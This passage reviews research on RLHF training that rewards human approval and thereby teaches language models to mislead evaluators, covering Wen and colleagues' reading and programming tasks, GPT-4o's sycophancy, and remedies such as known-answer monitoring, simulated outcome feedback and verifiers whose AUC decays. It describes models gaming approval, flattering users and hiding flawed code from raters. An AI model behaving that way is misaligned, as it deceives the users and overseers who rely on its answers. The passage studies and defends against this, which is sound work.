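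Wen and colleagues tested people only before and after training, so they did not observe a whole curve like this one. Their study also can't show whether a stronger penalty or an earlier stop would have avoided the problem.

### More time, more expertise and better tools

The obvious remedy is to give evaluators more time or to choose more skilled ones. On the reading task, evaluators used all three minutes they were given, so a longer limit might well have helped. Groups of three to five people produced the answer key with no time limit. But the researchers did not vary the evaluators' time or expertise, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

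Extra effort did not help much on the programming task. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each program after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes. The training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so more tests of the same kind would probably miss the same errors. Skilled evaluators would need to write harder tests. The GPT-4o update is some evidence that expertise helps, since OpenAI's testers had doubts that its users did not share. But the testers did not identify the problem, and OpenAI overruled them.

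Evaluators could also use tools, such as another language model that criticizes each answer. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a different tool, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

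### Checks against known answers

There is better evidence for using known answers. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness, and evaluators judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO alone, had taught the models to mislead people.

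Developers can also use known answers to monitor a run without training on them. The simplest way is to track correctness and stop when it falls. They can also show evaluators some of the wrong answers and track the share that evaluators accept. If that share rises, the developer has reason to distrust approval on similar tasks that have no answer key. On the reading task with the general reward, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the error rates assumed earlier for OpenAI's sweeps, a test needs only about 70 wrong answers per checkpoint to detect that rise.

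A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer ignores the steps behind it, so a model may guess the answer and then make up the reasoning. In the reading runs trained for correctness, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure".

Some forms of sycophancy can be checked against an answer key. A test can include a user's wrong suggestion and measure how often the model agrees, as Dandapanthula and colleagues did with trivia questions. Such tests would have missed some of what went wrong with GPT-4o, such as encouraging angry users to act on impulse, because that is not a factual error.

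### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask people to rate a response after they have seen its consequences. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer is pleased with the conversation and gives a thumbs-up, but would give a low rating once the television arrived without the feature.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating this delay. A person or a language model acts on the assistant's advice, another model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator rates the assistant only afterward. The assistant should gain less from raising false hopes, because the rating no longer depends on what the user expects to happen. But the rating is only as reliable as the simulated outcome, and a purchase is much easier to simulate than the effects of emotional advice over several months.

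In its first post on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would make a related change by revising how it collects feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, but it gave no results.

Real delayed feedback is poorly suited to early stopping because a run like Llama 2's ends within two days, whereas people may need weeks to find out whether advice was good. A developer could keep several checkpoints and choose between them later, but users would have to try the worse ones in the meantime. Simulated outcomes are fast enough to use during a run. Both kinds of feedback were proposed for training a model, so neither proposal is direct evidence about when to stop.

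### Checks that decay as the policy improves

Human approval can keep rising when it should fall. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that the score from a check on one part of the reward can instead fall when nothing is wrong. The paper considers tasks with two requirements, F and M, and a verifier that scores only F. A developer tests the verifier on the policy's latest outputs by measuring its AUC, which is how often it ranks a fully successful output above a failed one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

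Some of the failed outputs violate F, while the others satisfy F and fail only on M. If q is the share of failures that satisfy F, then

AUC = (1 − q)·A_own + q·A_cross.

A_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from outputs that violate F. A_cross measures how well it separates successes from outputs that fail only on M, which it isn't designed to detect. A perfect verifier for F has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of 0.5, so its AUC is 1 − q/2. As the policy learns to satisfy F, q approaches 1, and the AUC of even a perfect verifier approaches 0.5.

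The researchers observed this on school mathematics problems, where F required the model to put its answer in a box. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98% and the overall success rate from 30% to 65%. The verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but the verifier could still recognize unboxed answers with 99.5% accuracy. A developer who took the falling AUC as a sign of a broken reward would have stopped a run that was going well. Cieślak and Łubiński warn against using AUC alone to stop training early, choose a verifier or decide when to retrain one.

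Retraining the verifier in response to the false alarm can make it worse at recognizing violations. In a separate task, designing heart-signal software for small devices, F was a limit on time and memory. The original verifiers had an AUC of 1.00 for recognizing violations in the starting policies' outputs. After retraining on later outputs, with labels for overall success, this fell to between 0.52 and 0.91. The later outputs contained few violations to learn from. When the researchers labeled F directly and mixed earlier outputs back in, the AUC stayed at 1.00. This supports Anthropic's choice to add each week's comparisons to the old ones instead of replacing them.

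The same arithmetic would apply to a check for flattery, although Cieślak and Łubiński did not study human ratings or retrain any verifier the size of a large language model. Suppose a developer tests whether a reward for candor ranks good answers above bad ones, using only the latest policy's answers. Once the policy rarely flatters, most bad answers will be bad for other reasons, and the developer will learn little from the test about whether the reward still detects flattery. The developer could keep a fixed set of flattering answers and check throughout training that the reward, or the human evaluators, still score them low. The developer would need to add to the set regularly, because a policy can learn kinds of flattery that the old answers don't contain.
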